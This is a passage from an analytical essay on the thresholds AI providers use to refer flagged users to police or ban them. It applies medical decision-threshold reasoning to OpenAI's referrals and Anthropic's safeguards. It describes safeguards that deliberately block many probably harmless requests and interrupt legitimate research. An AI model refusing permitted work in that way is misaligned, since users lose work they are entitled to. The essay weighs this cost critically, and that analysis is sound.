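OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary explains that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat, and that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new rules. This strongly suggests that the company now considers its old threshold too high. Like a broader definition of ILI, the new criteria should catch more real cases but also more people who would never have hurt anyone.

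One case cannot show where the threshold should be, because that also depends on how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed whose owners did nothing violent, and OpenAI has not published that number. If one such user in 1,000 would go on to attack, referring all of them would be justified only if the benefit of one correct referral outweighed the harm of 999 wrong ones. Many people would accept 999 wrong referrals to prevent an attack of this size. But the police might not prevent every attack they heard about, and if they stopped half, the expected benefit of a correct referral would be half as large.

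A calculation like this can also count the danger twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that doctors make this error when they define a disease by the same outcome the treatment is meant to prevent. If a "true case" means a user who will carry out an attack, p is very small and B is the full value of preventing an attack. If it means a user who seriously discusses violence, p is much larger, but B must be reduced because most of these users will never attack. Combining the larger p with the larger B would greatly exaggerate the case for calling the police.

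OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for judging the figure. O'Leary's letter says that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products, so the referrals involve roughly one user in a million or fewer. To estimate the referrals' PPV, outsiders would need to know how many led police to a credible threat.

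### How many false flags are worth accepting

Some people would accept very many false flags because missing one campaign could be catastrophic. Anthropic took a version of this view when it deliberately made Claude Fable 5's safeguards block many requests that were probably harmless. The threshold rule supports this argument for mild responses, such as human review. If stopping a campaign account were worth 1,000,000 units instead of 10,000, human review would be worthwhile above 0.012%, and the provider should have people read all 100,000 flags.

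The same assumption also lowers the threshold for a ban without review from 91% to 9%, so the provider could ban about ten innocent users for each campaign account. If the imagined catastrophe is large enough, this argument would justify almost any action. A provider relying on it should therefore also estimate how likely its action is to prevent the harm. Some operators Anthropic banned were back within days. If a ban had only a 1% chance of preventing a loss of 1,000,000 units, its benefit would be 10,000 units, and the threshold would return to 91%.

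Others object that monitoring on this scale burdens innocent people and discourages legitimate research. O'Leary, writing for a company under pressure to report more, also cites the privacy of the vast majority of users who do nothing wrong. The threshold rule can understate these harms because it includes only harm to users the provider acts against. A biologist who has never been flagged may still avoid asking about a virus for fear of losing their account, and H doesn't include that lost work. Complaints from security professionals and other users suggest that safeguards have interrupted legitimate work, but they don't measure how much research people have given up.

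The comparison with medicine is also weakest here. A patient who takes an unnecessary antiviral bears the side effects, but might have benefited from the drug and could have refused it, whereas a wrongly banned user is harmed to protect others and has no say. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients give the harms of treatment more or less weight than its benefits, and a provider could similarly give extra weight to the harm it does to innocent users. Counting that harm five times would raise the simple threshold for a ban from 50% to 83%. It would raise the threshold for automated review only from 0.02% to 0.1%, just enough to rule out automated review of a single flag at 0.09%.
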